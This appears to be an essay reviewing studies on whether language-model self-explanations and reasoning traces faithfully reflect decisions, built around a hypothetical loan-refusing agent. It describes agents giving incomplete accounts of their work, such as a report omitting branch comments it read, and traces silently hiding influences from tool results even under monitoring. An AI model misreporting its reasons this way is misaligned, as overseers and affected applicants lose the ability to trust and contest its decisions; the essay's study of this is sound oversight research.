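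Even checking the logic of a trace doesn't settle whether it is faithful, because an invalid trace may accurately record a flawed process or misreport a sound one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on valid solutions to school mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of their correct answers came with invalid traces. Models trained on partly scrambled solutions were nearly as accurate, although none of their traces passed the validity check. The paper notes that the study didn't measure faithfulness.

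An improper reason in a trace is still good grounds for investigating, but the absence of one doesn't show that the decision was proper. Suppose the branch comment decides 20 of 100 refusals, and the traces mention its influence in 70 percent of those cases, about the average in Young's experiment. An auditor who reads all 100 traces will find 14 that mention it, which is plenty to discover that the bank has a problem. But the comment also decided 6 of the other 86 refusals.

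### Predicting the next answer

Planted hints mislead newer models less often, so researchers have fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. The false loan letter would fail this test, because it would lead a reader to predict wrongly that the bank would approve the same applicant with twelve years of employment.

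Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models questions about people described in existing datasets, for example whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person who differed in at most two characteristics, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

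An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent eliminates a quarter of the errors, so its gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25 percent. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains between 11 and 37 percent.

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, but most of that information doesn't seem to come from special access to the model's workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, about nine tenths of the gain remained. It fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 percent for Claude 4.5.

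Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In the income task, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, and not when sex, race or age did, so most of the errors there don't look like attempts to hide a bias.

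People gained less from explanations than the predicting models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. It is a bad sign that confidence rose so much more than accuracy, though the study is small and GPT-4 is an old model.

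### Fit with the person and the moment

Self-explanations have a clear advantage in situatedness. A language model can shorten or translate an explanation, or respond when the reader says it makes no sense. A heat map can't do any of this without additional software.

For Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, 23 older adults discussed explanations from an imaginary home assistant called Rosey. There were eleven couples and one person who took part alone, all from a programme for people with mild cognitive impairment and their partners. They looked at storyboards in which Rosey reminded someone to stretch or warned of smoke in the kitchen, then gave one of four reasons:

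- something the person had told Rosey earlier
- a reading from a sensor or smartwatch
- a guess based on what the person had been doing
- a confidence score, such as "I'm about 95% confident that I detected smoke"

For routine reminders, people rated reasons drawn from earlier conversations most positively, and these seemed warm and attentive. For emergencies, they preferred brief explanations based on sensor readings. One participant said they would be "pretty mad" if Rosey was too sweet while the kitchen might be on fire. Confidence scores did worst in both settings, and one woman wanted to know what the 92 percent in another example was based on.

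Participants wanted a short explanation first and the chance to ask for more, rather than every reason at once. They also disliked chatbots that end the conversation when someone gets frustrated. Partners imagined a daily summary of things like how often Rosey had reminded someone to eat, so they could tell when to step in.

The storyboards show what people think they would want, not how they would behave with a real assistant. They also can't show whether people would notice a false reason, because GPT-4 wrote the explanations for imaginary events. This matters most for the reasons people found warmest, because a person with memory problems may be unable to check what they supposedly told the assistant last week, even if they can check a smoke detector. One participant, whose watch often gave wrong readings during walks, asked about Rosey, "Will she know when she's wrong? And what will she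 do then?"

Raw reasoning traces are not adapted to the reader. In the user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), traces from DeepSeek-R1 got the lowest ratings for interpretability and took more effort to read than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long traces were repetitive and lacked a summary, and some searched the web to verify a step. A summary is easier to read, but it may leave out details beyond any the trace already omitted.

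### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a language model. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions that each had two possible answers, using a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared the model's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, and varied whether each came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

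| Participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good aid should. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

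Visible contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the fictional model answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People still agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, all by accident, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

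Palod and colleagues studied problems that people could follow but not solve. They gave 125 high school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw one type of explanation and judged eight answers. The middle column of percentages can be calculated from the other two.

| Participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
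|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Reasons why the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace judged as many answers correctly as people who saw the reasons for and against, but they accepted more of the wrong answers and rejected fewer of the right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the reasons for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Reasons for and against would be the better choice for a medical dose, where accepting a wrong answer could be disastrous. However, each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 47 and 53 percent could be due to chance.

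Making a trace easier to read may not help people judge it. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting parts of a trace helped people recognise correct answers but made incorrect ones more persuasive.

### What people can check, undo or dispute

A source helps people contest an answer only if it is relevant and they open it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still answered incorrectly, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite research that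 found inaccurate citations in AI search engines and invented ones in ChatGPT's medical answers, so sources in real products may help people less than the experiment suggests.

A source also supports only certain kinds of claims. If a chatbot says that a medicine is unsafe with alcohol, a user can check this in the official leaflet. If the bank's letter links to a rule about length of employment, the applicant can confirm that the rule exists, but not that the model applied it.

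With agents, people also need to know what the system did. An agent's own report is another self-explanation and may be wrong in the same ways. A log is different if ordinary software records each action as it happens, without relying on the language model's account. For the refused loan, it might contain these entries:

- 09:14: opened the application form
- 09:14: requested the credit file and found one open loan
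- 09:15: opened the branch comments
- 09:16: changed the status to "refused" and sent the letter

The log shows that the agent read the branch comments, which it left out of its report ("I checked the credit file, compared it with the rules and sent the refusal"), and that it never requested earlier employment records. A clerk could restore the application's status but could not recall the letter. The log can't prove that the comments caused the refusal. To establish that, someone has to run the case again without them.

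Explanations are particularly likely to omit information that an agent found for itself. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights on questions where the user's preferences might influence the answer, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The user's politics appeared either in the request or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or browsing history. Some versions summarised the preference, while others left the model to infer it.

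The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference without the trace recording a decision to do so:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces record it)

Silent influence is the share of answers that follow the preference without recording it in their traces. If half of the answers follow the preference and 80 percent of their traces record it, silent influence is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. If only 40 percent record it, silent influence is 30 percent. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a request. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between requests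 and tools by at most 7 points.

The researchers filled in the tool requests themselves, so the models didn't choose what to look up. The study also examined traces written before the answer, not reports written after it. But if the traces often omit what an email contributed, there is little reason to expect reports to include it. Anyone disputing an agent's decision should therefore ask for the log and the documents the agent retrieved.

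### Fluent reasons and checkable ones

One view is that fluency makes self-explanations more dangerous than attribution charts. A confusing chart may prompt a question, whereas the loan letter leaves the applicant with nothing to ask about. Palod and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw each explanation on its own trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. A chart also comes from a defined calculation that another person can repeat on the same model, while asking a language model for its reasons again only produces more text.

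None of these experiments compared self-explanations with attribution charts on the same decisions. People misread charts too, as the study of the fictional credit card applicant showed. The case against self-explanations is strongest when readers must act on a reason they can't test, such as the reason given for refusing them a loan.

The opposing view is that language models can point people to evidence outside the model. A link to the right page of the leaflet can show a patient whether a medical answer is true, which a chart of the words that influenced the answer can't do. Kim and colleagues' results support this view for factual questions, if the sources are sound and people open them. The results also suggest that systems should show the source before the explanation, or instead of it, although the experiment didn't test the order.

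For decisions about people, a test on the model itself serves the same purpose as a sound source. Before sending its letter, the bank's software could change the applicant's two years of employment to six and run the application again. The model would still reject it, so the software would block the letter and pass the case to an employee, who would find the branch comment in the file.
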